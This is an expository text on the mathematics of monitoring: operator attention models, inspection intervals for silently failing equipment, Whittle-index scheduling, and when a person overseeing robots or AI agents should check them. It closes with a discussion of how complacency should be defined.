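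The published fractions fit a recording of only about 14 minutes, with about ten looks at strangers and four or five at the tote board, so the fractions for those two are rough. They still suggest that, if a stranger was on the screen throughout, looks at it were about 80 or 90 seconds apart, so each came long after the memory of its position would have started to fade.

In Moray, Richards and Brophy (1984), in *Visual Attention to Radar Displays*, the controller's eyes go to a feature of the display because uncertainty about it has grown and because two aircraft may be about to come dangerously close. The uncertainty comes mainly from forgetting, which the model represents as a two-dimensional diffusion. The remembered position drifts at random from where the controller last saw the aircraft, as a speck of dust drifts in still water. If the drift has a variance of s² per second in each direction,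 the chance that the memory is wrong by more than a distance R after t seconds is

e^(−R² / 2s²t)

and this chance reaches a tolerable level p after

t = R² / (2s² × ln(1/p)) seconds

In an invented example, s is half a mile after one second and the controller tolerates a 5 percent risk. The controller can wait 67 seconds before looking again if an error of 10 miles would matter, 17 seconds if 5 miles would, and 4 seconds if 2.5 miles would. Halving the distance cuts the interval to a quarter, so the controller must look much more often as aircraft converge. If each look takes two seconds, a controller could keep up with only about two pairs of aircraft at 2.5 miles. The real task is harder because the aircraft move while the controller is forgetting where they were.

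Moray and colleagues used their model to predict when controllers would have more information than they could handle. They compared it with controllers' eye movements during simulated and live practice interceptions, and called the validation preliminary. The study is among the few to test a sampling model on people doing their real job. Forgetting should matter a great deal in this task because the controller has to keep the whole airspace in mind. The study is not evidence that forgetting matters as much on a panel of dials with marked limits, where the operator may only need to remember that a reading was safe.

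### What a look costs the other instruments

Moray extended Sheridan's formula to many instruments by adding to the cost of each look the chance of missing something elsewhere. The next look at source i should come at the time t that maximises

V_i(t) − [c_i/t + Σ P_j(t)]

where V_i(t) is the value of the last reading after t seconds, c_i is what a look at i would cost if there were no other sources, and P_j(t) is the chance that source j will need a look at the same moment, weighted by how much j matters.

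This answers part of the objection that a pilot's penalty for looking changes from moment to moment. But the formula is a first approximation, as Moray acknowledged. It adds a probability to a cost per unit of time, so the weights have to convert one into the other, and he did not explain how to find them. It also uses the value of the reading at the moment of the next look, although the operator benefits from the reading during the whole interval. In the earlier boiler example with a single source, this error shortens the calculated best interval from 4.1 minutes to 3.0 but raises the total cost by only about 3 percent.

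Moray suggested that practised operators might carry out this calculation without being aware of it. He thought they acquire a separate mental program for each source, and that the program closest to its best moment determines where the eyes go next. If two are equally urgent, the choice between them is random. He supposed that these programs run regardless of the readings, but the Delft recordings contradict this, since people looked longer at a dial whose needle was near its threshold. The fighter-controller model does not have this fault, because the distance between the aircraft affects the next look.

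### One reading for two instruments

Every model so far has treated the instruments as independent, mostly for mathematical convenience. Moray pointed out that this assumption is especially unlikely to hold for machines, because engineers build them from parts that affect one another. An operator who knows the connections can learn about several variables by checking one instrument.

Consider a boiler in which water and steam are in contact, so that temperature follows pressure closely. Suppose that both readings have a time constant of 10 minutes and that the correlation between them, r, is 0.9. If the operator looks only at the pressure, the variance of the best guess of the temperature t minutes later is

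σ² × (1 − r² × ρ(t)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the temperature. Immediately after the look, the pressure reading accounts for 81 percent of the temperature's variance, although the operator has not looked at the thermometer.

Now suppose that the operator looks often enough to keep the standard deviation of both guesses at or below 0.8σ.

| How the operator looks | Minutes between looks | Looks per hour |
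|---|---|---|
| Treats the two dials as unrelated | 5.1 for each dial | 23.5 |
| Looks only at the pressure | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| Alternates, using each reading to update both guesses | 4.25 (8.5 for each dial) | 14.1 |

The operator who alternates between the dials meets the same standard with 40 percent fewer looks. An instructor who calculated the required interval for each dial separately would expect a look at the thermometer every 5.1 minutes, see one every 8.5 minutes, and wrongly conclude that the operator was neglecting it.

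The saving depends on the strength of the link and the accuracy the task requires. If the correlation were below about 0.77, watching the pressure alone would take more looks than treating the dials separately. Even at 0.9, an operator who needs to know the temperature to within 0.4σ cannot get that accuracy from the pressure, because the uncertainty in the temperature is 0.44σ immediately after a look.

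Whether real operators use such links to look less often is less certain. Only one of Senders' five students noticed when two of the needles had a correlation of 0.9. But the students had no reason to expect a link, and nothing on the panel could have explained it. Moray stressed that people who run a plant understand what causes what, and this knowledge is much more compact than a table of correlations. Someone who knows that a failed pump must starve the heat exchanger downstream does not need to check the exchanger's dials when the pump fails. The students' failure shows little about such operators, and an experiment on this would have to use people who know the physics of what they are watching.

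### What practice teaches

Moray called this knowledge an internal model, a representation of how the world behaves that is good enough to predict its next states from a small sample of information. He based the idea partly on the experiments with dials. According to Moray, beginners scan in widely different ways, and some go round the panel clockwise. After several hours, they look at each dial about as often as the sampling theorem requires and become less aware of what their eyes are doing. He inferred that they had unconsciously learned the statistics of each needle's movement. According to TU Delft's lecture slides *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, Moray still held in 1986 that experienced observers are more sensitive than beginners to the dynamics and statistics of the signals.

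The Delft experiments weaken that inference, because novices who could see the other needles moving had nearly the same looking rates as Senders' trained observers. Moray also reports that Hamilton did not get the same match with a task quite like Senders'. Hamilton suggested that the match appears only when people are working near their limit, and that those with effort to spare adopt conscious strategies of their own.

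Evidence from air traffic control fits the idea better. Krol found that controllers feel less loaded when they are directing an aircraft than when they are only watching its track. Moray's explanation is that a controller who has just given a pilot an instruction can predict roughly where the aircraft will be for some time, whereas one who is only watching has to keep checking what the pilot will do. Krol measured how loaded controllers felt, not how often they looked, so it is an inference that they look less often when directing an aircraft.

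Moray also expected that, with practice, operators would gradually stop checking a source that almost never showed anything of interest, since learning theory predicts that behaviour that is never rewarded will die out. He suggested that where operators call up displays on a screen, a computer could log which ones they had viewed and remind them of any they had left for too long.

### When the link breaks

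An operator who relies on a link between two variables needs the link to hold. Moray cites calculations by Baron and Berliner on the optimal-control model of a pilot, in which a wrong assumption about bandwidth did little harm but a wrong model of the controlled process caused large errors.

In the boiler example, suppose that a fault makes the temperature vary independently of the pressure, but the operator still infers the temperature from the pressure. Immediately after reading the pressure, the operator believes the error in the inferred temperature has a standard deviation of 0.44σ. It is actually 1.35σ, which is worse than the 1σ from always guessing the average without looking at any instrument.

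Something similar happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open at the top of the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and the reactor lost coolant while the water level in the tank stayed high. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, which is normally a sound inference.

The operator can guard against this by sometimes reading both dials together, although one of them seems redundant. In the boiler example, the two readings (each measured in its own standard deviations) differ by more than 0.9 only about 4 percent of the time while the link holds, but about 52 percent of the time once it has broken. Three well-spaced pairs of readings taken after the break would include at least one difference that large about nine times in ten. A dial-by-dial calculation counts these looks only as readings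 of the two variables and omits their value as tests of the model.

The optimal rate, which Moray later called eutactic, therefore depends on whether the operator knows how the plant fits together, and it changes for both kinds of operator when the plant changes. An instructor cannot tell the two apart from eye movements alone. An operator who checks only the pressure, once every four minutes, may be an expert or may have forgotten the thermometer. The instructor could find out by breaking the link between pressure and temperature in a simulator and timing how long the operator takes to notice.

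## Inspection intervals for equipment that fails silently

An operator who checks a machine once an hour may take up to an hour to notice that it has failed. The right interval is easier to work out for a machine than for a needle, because the machine either works or has failed, and it stays failed until someone repairs it. Checking it is more like watching reliable automation than watching Senders' dials. Some failures, like a light bulb's, are obvious at once, but as Munford (1976) points out in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, only an inspection shows whether a safety valve still works.

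Reliability engineers worked on this problem separately from the psychologists, focusing on equipment such as stored missiles and standby generators. At the RAND Corporation, Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, looked for the interval between checks that gives the most readiness for the money. Munford reports that Barlow and Hunter proposed a model the same year with a fixed cost for each check and a fixed loss for each unit of time a failure goes unnoticed. They developed the theory with Proschan in a 1963 article, and Barlow and Proschan included it in their 1965 book on reliability.

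### The square-root formula

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, each check costs c, and an unnoticed failure causes damage D per hour. The operator checks the machine every T hours and repairs it if it has failed.

Looking costs c/T per hour. A failure is about equally likely to happen at any moment between two looks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half an interval and does DT/2 of damage. Failures happen λ times an hour, so

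cost per hour ≈ c/T + λDT/2

Setting the slope of this sum to zero gives −c/T² + λD/2 = 0, and the best interval is

T* = √(2c/λD)

If an inspection costs 1, an unnoticed failure costs 200 an hour and the machine fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the best interval is √10 hours, or about 3.2 hours. Failures then go unnoticed for about 1.6 hours on average. Inspections and unnoticed failures each cost about 0.32 per hour, and these two costs are always equal at the best interval.

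The costs c and D affect the best interval only through their ratio. Here a look costs as much as 18 seconds of unnoticed failure, and an operator who knows that doesn't need to know either cost in money. The cost curve is fairly flat around its minimum, as in the boiler example. Looking twice or half as often as the formula requires raises the total cost by 25 percent.

The formula has the same form as the classic one for how often a shop should reorder stock, as Nakagawa (2005) notes in *Inspection Policies*. The cost of a check corresponds to the fixed cost of placing an order, and the cost of leaving a failure undetected corresponds to the cost of storing goods. On average, a failure goes undetected for half the interval between checks, just as the shop holds half an order in stock.

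Checking at regular intervals is the best policy here, though not for a needle near its threshold. The model assumes a constant failure rate, so whenever the operator finds the machine working, its chances of failing later are the same as they were after the previous check. The model also assumes that a check takes no time, does no harm and always reveals the machine's true state.

### The exact equation

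The derivation treats failures as spread evenly over the interval. This is nearly true only when λT is small, meaning that the machine seldom fails between two checks. On average, failures come slightly before the middle of the interval, because a machine that has already failed cannot fail again. Munford traces this correction to the statistician Acheson Duncan. In the example, it lengthens the average delay by about three seconds.

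To get the exact cost, start from the chance that a working machine fails before the next look, which is 1 − e^(−λT). The operator therefore needs 1/(1 − e^(−λT)) looks on average to discover a failure. Multiplying by T gives the average time until discovery, and subtracting the machine's average working life, 1/λ, leaves the time that the failure went unnoticed. The cost of each failure, apart from the repair, is

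(c + DT)/(1 − e^(−λT)) − D/λ

and the interval that minimises it satisfies

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/D

In the example, λc/D = 0.000005, and the exact interval is about six seconds shorter than the approximate one. Munford also found that, at the exact optimum, each failure costs c + DT*, the cost of one inspection plus the loss over one whole interval, which is about 633 here.

The square-root formula becomes less accurate as λc/D grows. This ratio is the cost of one check divided by the loss from leaving a failure unnoticed for the machine's average lifetime. According to Munford's figures, the formula makes the interval 2 percent too long when the ratio is 0.01, 7 percent at 0.1 and 17 percent at 0.5. The ratio is tiny for an operator glancing at a reliable machine, so the error is small.

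Minimising the cost of each failure and minimising the cost per hour of a machine that keeps running for years give nearly the same interval when λT is small, but the intervals can differ greatly when inspections are expensive. *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) works through examples from a 1990 model by Baker that maximises profit per day. In one example, a machine earns $1,000 a day, fails on average once in 100 days and costs $5,000 to replace. If an inspection costs $100, the best interval is 4.66 days and the profit is $906.75 a day. The square-root formula gives 4.47 days, which reduces the profit by only a few cents.

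If an inspection costs $90,000, however, the best interval is about 467 days and the profit is about $9 a day. The square-root formula gives 134 days, and the owner would lose about $148 a day at that interval. If an inspection plus a replacement cost more than the $100,000 the machine earns over an average working life, the owner should not inspect it at all.

This limit is much higher than in the boiler example, where a look stopped being worthwhile once it cost as much as the loss from five minutes of never looking. It is higher because a failed machine, unlike the demand for steam, keeps doing damage until someone discovers it.

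### What happens when the machine becomes more reliable

Because of the square root, the number of looks should fall much more slowly than the failure rate. The table uses the costs from the example, 1 per look and 200 per hour of unnoticed failure, and varies only the machine's reliability.

| Average hours between failures | Best interval between looks (hours) | Average delay before the operator notices (hours) | Loss per failure | Total cost per hour |
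|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 316 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 16 | 3,162 | 0.063 |

From the second row to the last, the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, and the operator should look a tenth as often. Each failure then goes unnoticed ten times longer and does ten times the damage. But failures are 100 times rarer, so the total cost still falls tenfold.

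Looking a tenth as often minimizes the total cost, at 0.063 an hour. An operator who kept looking every 3.2 hours would almost eliminate losses from failures, but the looks would cost 0.32 an hour. An operator who looked a hundredth as often, every 316 hours, would spend almost nothing on looks but lose 0.32 an hour to failures, which would last more than six days on average. Either policy costs about five times the minimum.

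The formula gives a standard for judging people who monitor automation. Suppose a company replaces an automatic system with one that fails 100 times less often. According to the formula, its operators should cut their checks by 90 percent, though a supervisor who saw only that drop, or only the longer delay before someone noticed a failure, might call them complacent. Operators who cut their checks by 99 percent, in proportion to the failure rate, would be complacent, and operators who did not cut them at all would be too sceptical.

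Under Senders' rule, by contrast, a needle that moves 100 times more slowly needs checking a hundredth as often, because the rule holds the observer's accuracy fixed. The square root appears when the operator weighs accuracy against the cost of looking, as Sheridan's boiler operator does.

### Equipment that waits for an emergency

A standby generator that has failed does no damage until the power goes out, so its hourly loss, D, is not obvious. Munford shows that if emergencies happen at random, D is the loss from being without the equipment in an emergency divided by the average time between emergencies. This works as long as the interval between checks is much shorter than the time between emergencies.

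Suppose that a hospital loses mains power once a year on average and that a power cut without the generator would cost $1 million. A test run costs $200, and the generator fails once in 10,000 hours. The loss rate D is $1 million divided by 8,760 hours, or $114 an hour, and the best interval is 187 hours, about eight days. On that schedule the generator would be out of order in about 0.9 percent of power cuts.

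The same method could apply to an automatic system that is needed only occasionally, such as a collision warning. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the figures for how often emergencies happen and how much loss they cause, and for a rare disaster both may be guesses.

### Duncan's control charts

Manufacturers face a similar problem with machines that go out of adjustment. To make a control chart, an inspector measures a few parts at regular intervals and plots their average. If the average falls outside set limits, someone looks for the cause. In 1956 Duncan showed how to choose the number of parts in each sample, the time between samples and the width of the limits together to approximately maximize average net income. He assumed that the process keeps running during the search, and he did not count repairs as a cost of the chart.

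Let s be the cost of a sample, M the income lost per hour while the process is out of adjustment, λ the rate at which it goes out of adjustment, and P the chance that one sample reveals the problem. The inspector needs 1/P samples on average to catch it. Since the first comes half an interval after the problem starts, on average, the delay is (1/P − 1/2) intervals. Leaving out false alarms and the time taken to measure the parts, the best interval is approximately

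√(s / [λM × (1/P − 1/2)])

If a sample always reveals the problem, P is 1 and this becomes √(2s/λM), the formula for a machine that fails silently. Unlike in that case, Duncan's inspector can make a sample more likely to reveal the problem by measuring more parts.

In an invented example, each measurement costs $0.40, and the process goes out of adjustment once in 50 hours, after which the loss is $100 an hour. The fault shifts the average of the parts by one standard deviation, and the limits are the usual three standard errors either side of the target. A sample of five parts catches the shift 22 percent of the time, and the best schedule is one sample every half-hour, at a total cost of $8.00 an hour. A sample of sixteen catches it 84 percent of the time, and the best schedule is one sample every 2.2 hours, at $5.94 an hour. Checking less often but more thoroughly is cheaper here, so the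 number of checks an inspector makes would be a misleading measure of how well they monitor.

Munford considered the case where an inspector finds that a machine has failed but nobody knows when it happened. The company must then scrap or rework everything made since the last check that found the machine working. Each failure therefore affects a whole interval's output instead of half on average, and the best interval is approximately √(c/λD). With the numbers from the first example, that is 2.2 hours instead of 3.2. The same reasoning applies whenever a person has to redo all of an automatic system's work since they last verified it.

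### Proof tests

Chemical plants and oil platforms have automatic safety systems designed to shut down the process when something goes wrong. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the systems' built-in diagnostics miss some dangerous failures. A proof test is a periodic check for these hidden failures.

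Engineers usually choose the interval to meet a reliability target rather than by weighing costs. According to *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a page by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, the international process industry standard IEC 61511 bases the frequency of proof tests on the average probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the system is out of order when the plant needs it. For a single device whose hidden failures happen at a constant rate λ, this probability is about λT/2, where T is the time between tests.

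If a device has two hidden dangerous failures per million hours, and the average probability that it is in a failed state must stay below 1 percent, the test interval must be shorter than 2 × 0.01/λ, where λ is the failure rate. That is 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. For a device 100 times more reliable, the same target allows 114 years between tests. Under the square-root formula, a 14-month interval would grow to only about 11 years.

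A risk target keeps the risk constant, whereas the cost formula keeps reducing it as long as a test prevents more loss than it costs. A target makes sense when the law sets the tolerable risk or when nobody can agree on the price of an accident. But it gives the owner of a very reliable device no reason to test it, even if a test would be cheap.

Testing is often expensive. Risknowlogy notes that a full test of a safety function may interrupt the process, so the cost of a check can include lost production. Failure rates on an installation may also differ from the designers' estimates. A guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, includes procedures for recalculating these rates during operation and changing the test intervals.

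Some regulators fix the intervals themselves. For offshore oil and gas installations in US federal waters, *Production safety system testing*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, gave these limits in August 2026:

| Device | Required test | Longest time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subsurface safety valve (closes off a well) controlled from the surface | Twice a year | 6 months |
| Pressure relief valve | Once a year | 12 months |
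| Pneumatic or electronic pressure switch | Monthly | 6 weeks |
| Electronic pressure transmitter | Every 3 months | 120 days |

Companies must test more often if operating conditions warrant it.

The rule allows nearly three times as long between tests of a pressure transmitter as between tests of a switch. If tests and unnoticed failures cost the same for both, the square-root formula would justify this difference if the transmitter failed about one-eighth as often. A fixed target would justify it if the transmitter failed about one-third as often. The rule gives no failure rates or costs, so it does not show whether the intervals were based on either method.

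We can still work backwards from an interval to the loss that would justify it. Suppose a subsurface valve fails once in 50 years and a test costs $5,000. Six months is the best interval if D is 2c/(λT²), or $2 million a year. If the well needs the valve once in 100 years, this amounts to valuing the resulting accident at $200 million. An engineer who thinks an accident would cost far more, or that valves fail more often, has a reason to test more often.

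An earlier version of the rule, *Production safety-system testing and records*, in force in 2013, also required tests of these valves at least every six months. But it counted a valve as defective if it leaked more than 200 cubic centimetres of liquid a minute, and the current limit is 400. Fewer valves fail under the looser limit, so the failure rate in the formula is lower. If nothing else had changed, the best interval would have become longer.

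## Sharing looks among many machines: restless bandits

The square-root formula gives the best interval for one machine when each look has a fixed cost. With forty machines, the main cost of looking at one is not looking at the other thirty-nine, so it depends on how long ago the operator saw each of those. Moray's formula for many instruments included this cost but gave no way to calculate it. Mathematicians found a way while working on a problem about gambling.

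### From slot machines to restless bandits

A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts and must decide which to play next. Each pull reveals something about that machine only. Mathematicians call choices like this *bandit problems*, and they also arise when doctors test new treatments or companies choose between research projects. Gittins and Jones found a simple solution to one large group of them, as Niño-Mora (2023) explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. They calculated a number, called an *index*, for each option from that option's own characteristics and current state. If rewards count for less the later they come, always choosing the option with the highest index is the best possible policy.

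Their proof requires that an option doesn't change while nobody chooses it. This is true of a slot machine but not of a pump, which can fail while the operator is looking elsewhere. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the requirement and called the result a *restless* bandit problem. One of his examples was a group of aircraft tracking enemy submarines, which keep moving when no aircraft is watching them. An operator who has many machines but can watch only one at a time has the same problem.

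### The price of a look

Whittle's method first relaxes the rule that the operator can look at only one machine at a time. The operator may look at several machines at once, or at none, as long as the average number of looks stays within what one person can manage. The method then replaces this limit with a penalty for each look. Each machine becomes a separate problem, because whether a look is worth the penalty no longer depends on the other machines.

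For each machine, the analyst finds the penalty per look at which looking now and waiting a little longer are equally good. This penalty is the machine's Whittle index. The operator then goes back to looking at one machine at a time, always the one with the highest index.

For a machine that fails silently, the index follows from the square-root formula. At a price of p per look, the best interval is √(2p/λD). If the operator last saw the machine working t hours ago, looking and waiting are equally good when t equals this interval, which gives

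index = λDt²/2

Suppose machine A has a failure rate of 0.001 per hour, loses 200 an hour while a failure goes unnoticed, and was working 3 hours ago. Machine B has a failure rate of 0.004, loses 100 an hour, and was working 2 hours ago.

index of A = 0.001 × 200 × 3² / 2 = 0.9

index of B = 0.004 × 100 × 2² / 2 = 0.8

The operator should look at A next. If a look also takes 1 unit of effort, neither machine is due yet, and A will be due in about ten minutes.

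B's expected loss is currently higher, at 0.8 an hour against 0.6 for A. But it also builds up faster after a look, so B will soon need another one, and the benefit of looking at A lasts longer.

The method works only if raising the price never makes a look worthwhile where it was not worthwhile before. Whittle called such problems *indexable*. A silent failure passes this test, because a higher price always lengthens the best interval. Tripathi and Modiano (2019), in *A Whittle Index Approach to Minimizing Functions of Age of Information*, proved that the same is true whenever the loss rate never falls as the last look gets older. They were studying sensors that take turns sending updates to a base station, but their formula also applies to an operator's looks. With short time steps, it becomes

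index = t × (current loss rate) − (total expected loss since the last look)

For the boiler in the earlier example, this index levels off at 5, the cost at which looking stopped being worthwhile. For machine A, it levels off only at 200,000. An operator can therefore go a very long time without checking a needle that drifts back to its average if other sources are more urgent, but a machine that might have failed will eventually take priority over almost everything else.

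### Why the biggest current risk is the wrong guide

A simpler rule, close to Carbonell's, is to look wherever the expected loss is highest right now. Mathematicians call such short-sighted rules *myopic*.

Suppose an operator has two machines and can look at one of them each hour. Each machine loses 200 an hour while a failure goes unnoticed. The reliable one fails once in 1,000 hours and the other nine times as often. The table shows the expected loss per hour if the operator looks at the reliable machine at different intervals and at the other machine in all remaining hours.

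| Hours between looks at the reliable machine | Loss from the reliable machine | Loss from the other machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The myopic rule sends the operator to the reliable machine only every ninth or tenth hour, when its expected loss has caught up with the other machine's. This is no better than simply alternating. The index sends the operator there every fourth hour, which is the best schedule. (When waiting means waiting a whole hour, the index is λDt(t + 1)/2. Machines A and B would then tie at 1.2.)

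The myopic rule makes the number of looks proportional to λD, while the index, like the square-root formula, makes it proportional to the square root of λD. An operator who always checks the machine with the biggest current risk therefore checks the reliable machines too rarely.

### How many machines the operator has

The price also measures what a look is worth when the operator is busy. Suppose an operator can make ten looks an hour and has twenty machines like A and twenty like B. The price that uses exactly ten looks an hour is about 2.3, and at that price the operator should look at each A every 4.8 hours and each B every 3.4 hours. If the company adds twenty more of each, the price rises to 9.3 and both intervals double.

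An instructor who sees an operator look at an A machine every 9.7 hours therefore cannot tell whether the operator is complacent without knowing how many other machines there are. This interval is the best one with eighty machines, but twice as long as it should be with forty. If anyone is at fault in the eighty-machine case, it is whoever assigned the machines.

### How good the index rule is

Finding the best schedule exactly requires considering the machines in combination. If the operator last looked at each of ten machines between one and twenty hours ago, there are about ten trillion combinations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1999), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, proved that the restless bandit problem is complete for polynomial space, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Their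 result covers restless bandits in general, and special cases can be easy. If all the machines are identical, for example, the operator should look at the one they have left longest, and doesn't need to know λ or D.

Whittle expected his index rule to be nearly optimal when there are many machines and the operators can look at a fixed share of them at a time. Weber and Weiss (1990) proved in *On an index policy for restless bandits* that, as a group of similar projects grows, the best achievable reward per project approaches the reward under Whittle's relaxed rule. So enforcing the limit at every moment barely lowers the reward per project in a large group. The index rule itself achieves this reward only if, roughly, the mix of states in the group settles into the same steady pattern wherever it starts, instead of cycling for ever. Niño-Mora notes that this condition is usually hard to check,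 though Weber and Weiss showed that it holds for projects with three states.

The guarantee is of little use for one person with a handful of machines, but Tripathi and Modiano proved that the index rule is exactly optimal for two sources, even if their costs differ, as long as every look succeeds. For four sources, they found a case where the rule was not optimal, but its cost was only 0.7 percent above the minimum.

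Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, considered sources that switch at random between a good and a bad state, which the observer sees only by checking. An example is a radio channel that is sometimes free and sometimes busy. They found a formula that makes the index quick to calculate, and showed that the index rule is optimal for identical sources under certain conditions. In that case the user needs to know only whether a good channel is more likely than a bad one to be good in the next period, not the probabilities themselves. However, a radio user looks for good states, whereas an operator looks for failures.

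Repair problems are closer to the operator's problem. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2022), in *Partially observable restless bandits with restarts*, simulated machines whose condition the repairer learns only after resetting them. The index rule did better than the myopic rule and came close to the optimum.

*Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) proves that the index rule can perform arbitrarily badly when the operator cannot interrupt a job, even with only two machines. Suppose one machine earns 10 an hour, breaks down after about 10 hours and takes an hour to repair. The other also earns 10 an hour and runs for about 100 hours, but takes 1,000 hours to repair. When the second machine breaks down while the first is running, the index rule sends the operator to repair it, because its index is positive and the first machine needs nothing. The first machine soon breaks down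 too and stands idle for the rest of the 1,000 hours. The two machines together earn about 1.8 an hour, whereas an operator who ignored the second machine would earn 9.1.

The index does not include what could go wrong on other machines while the operator is busy with one. A glance at a dial is too short for this to matter, but an operator who finds something wrong may have to spend an hour investigating it.

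### One person and several robots

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses the Whittle index to decide which robots people should help. The robots deliver packages in a simulated city and sometimes get stuck, for example when they lose track of where they are. A stuck robot stays stuck until a person takes over. People can also take over working robots to speed them up. At every step, a computer ranks the robots by index and assigns the available operators to those at the top.

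With up to four robots and two operators, the index rule was at most about 13 percent worse than the best possible schedule. It did worst when there were many robots per operator. With larger fleets, the researchers could not calculate the optimum, but the index rule beat every simpler rule they tried, including a myopic one. The worst of these sent operators only to robots that were already stuck. For nine robots and three operators, the index rule took less than two millionths of a second to choose, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

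The computer in this model can always see which robots are stuck, so the person's attention is scarce only because helping them takes time. The results would therefore apply to an operator with reliable alarms, but not to one who has to discover silent failures.

### One person and several AI agents

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a person who has given tasks to several AI agents at once. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, which may not contain the answer, or ask the person, who answers one question at a time. Delays, searches and questions all have costs.

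They proved that no score calculated separately for each task can always identify the question to answer first. In their example, task A is the most urgent, and its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 percent chance. Task C is the least urgent, and its agent has no chance. The table shows the expected total cost.

| Tasks waiting | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
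|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent one. Once C is waiting too, the person should answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. The best order of A and B therefore depends on C, and scores computed separately for each task, such as Whittle's index and Carbonell's priority, cannot reflect this. The difficulty is smaller for silent machines, because a machine cannot solve its own problem while it waits. Tripathi and Modiano showed that with up to three sources, some set of separate scores is always optimal.

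Wang and colleagues instead estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing one person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average cost of their method was 0.07 percent above the minimum. When each task was treated as if it had its own person, the cost averaged 1.24 percent above the minimum and was 21 percent above it in the worst case. The advantage of the pairwise method grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3 percent with four to 12.1 percent with 48.

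The method was also tested on AI agents doing purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, it saved an average of 11.2 percent over treating the tasks separately. There were only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them. When the person was always available, the method saved little or nothing.

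*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) studies a single agent working through a long task. A person can inspect its work at only some stages, and the aim is to choose the stages that best balance the quality of the result against the effort of checking.

### What the models assume about the person

These simulations included no real people, so they test the schedules for a person who behaves exactly as the models assume. The operators in the robot study are identical, and their chances of success depend on the robot and where it is, not on how long they have been working. The person overseeing the AI agents is equally likely to be available in every period and never gives a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that real people tend to check in for a while and answer several questions together.

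In the robot study, operators can also switch between robots without losing time. In practice, someone who takes over a robot has to work out where it is and what has gone wrong. Niño-Mora cites a proof by Banks and Sundaram that index rules are generally not optimal once switching carries a penalty, even when unchosen options don't change. An operator who switched whenever another machine's index rose slightly above the current one's could spend much of the day working out what each machine was doing.

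An operator following the silent-failure index without help would have to know each machine's failure rate, its loss rate and when they last looked at it. An instructor should therefore not expect an unaided operator to match the index look by look, but it would be reasonable to compare how often the operator looks at each type of machine over a whole shift with how often the index would. A computer that logged the looks, as Moray suggested, could also show which machine to check next.

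The models also leave out fatigue, though the mathematics can represent it. One of Whittle's own examples was a pool of workers who tire on the job and recover while resting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on automation and oversight, argues that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. If so, the models should account for how each look affects the quality of later looks, and the best schedule might let the operator rest even when a machine is due for a check.

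## Why an optimal monitor still misses rare failures

Every policy worked out so far leaves gaps between looks, and a failure that begins in a gap can do its harm before the next look. Psychologists had been taking missed failures as evidence that people who watch automation are complacent. In 2000, Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* that an operator who looks at the best possible rate will also miss some failures. Bagheri and Jamieson write in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* that complacency implies looking too seldom, not missing signals. Proving complacency therefore requires first working out how often the person should have looked.

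Moray developed the idea in a 2003 article on monitoring, complacency and scepticism. He called operators complacent if they look less often than the optimum, sceptical if they look more often, and *eutactic* if they look at the optimal rate. All three terms describe how often operators look, regardless of which failures they catch. NASA's aviation incident reporting system defines complacency more loosely, as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) note in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. But whether the assumption is unjustified depends on how likely a failure is and how much a check would take from other tasks, so this definition also depends on an optimum.

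### Failures caught at the best interval

The machine in the earlier example fails on average once in 1,000 hours, and its operator should check it every 3.2 hours. Suppose an examiner counts a failure as caught only if the operator notices it within 30 minutes. Failures begin at random moments, so the operator catches only those that begin in the last half-hour before a look. If d is the time allowed and T the interval between looks, and T is longer than d,

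share of failures caught = d/T = 0.5/3.2 ≈ 16 percent

The operator has done exactly what the formula requires and fails the examiner's test five times out of six. With the same costs, the score gets worse as the machine gets better:

| Average hours between failures | Best interval between looks (hours) | Caught within 30 minutes (percent) | Failures missed per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 50 | 500 |
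| 1,000 | 3.2 | 16 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.98 |

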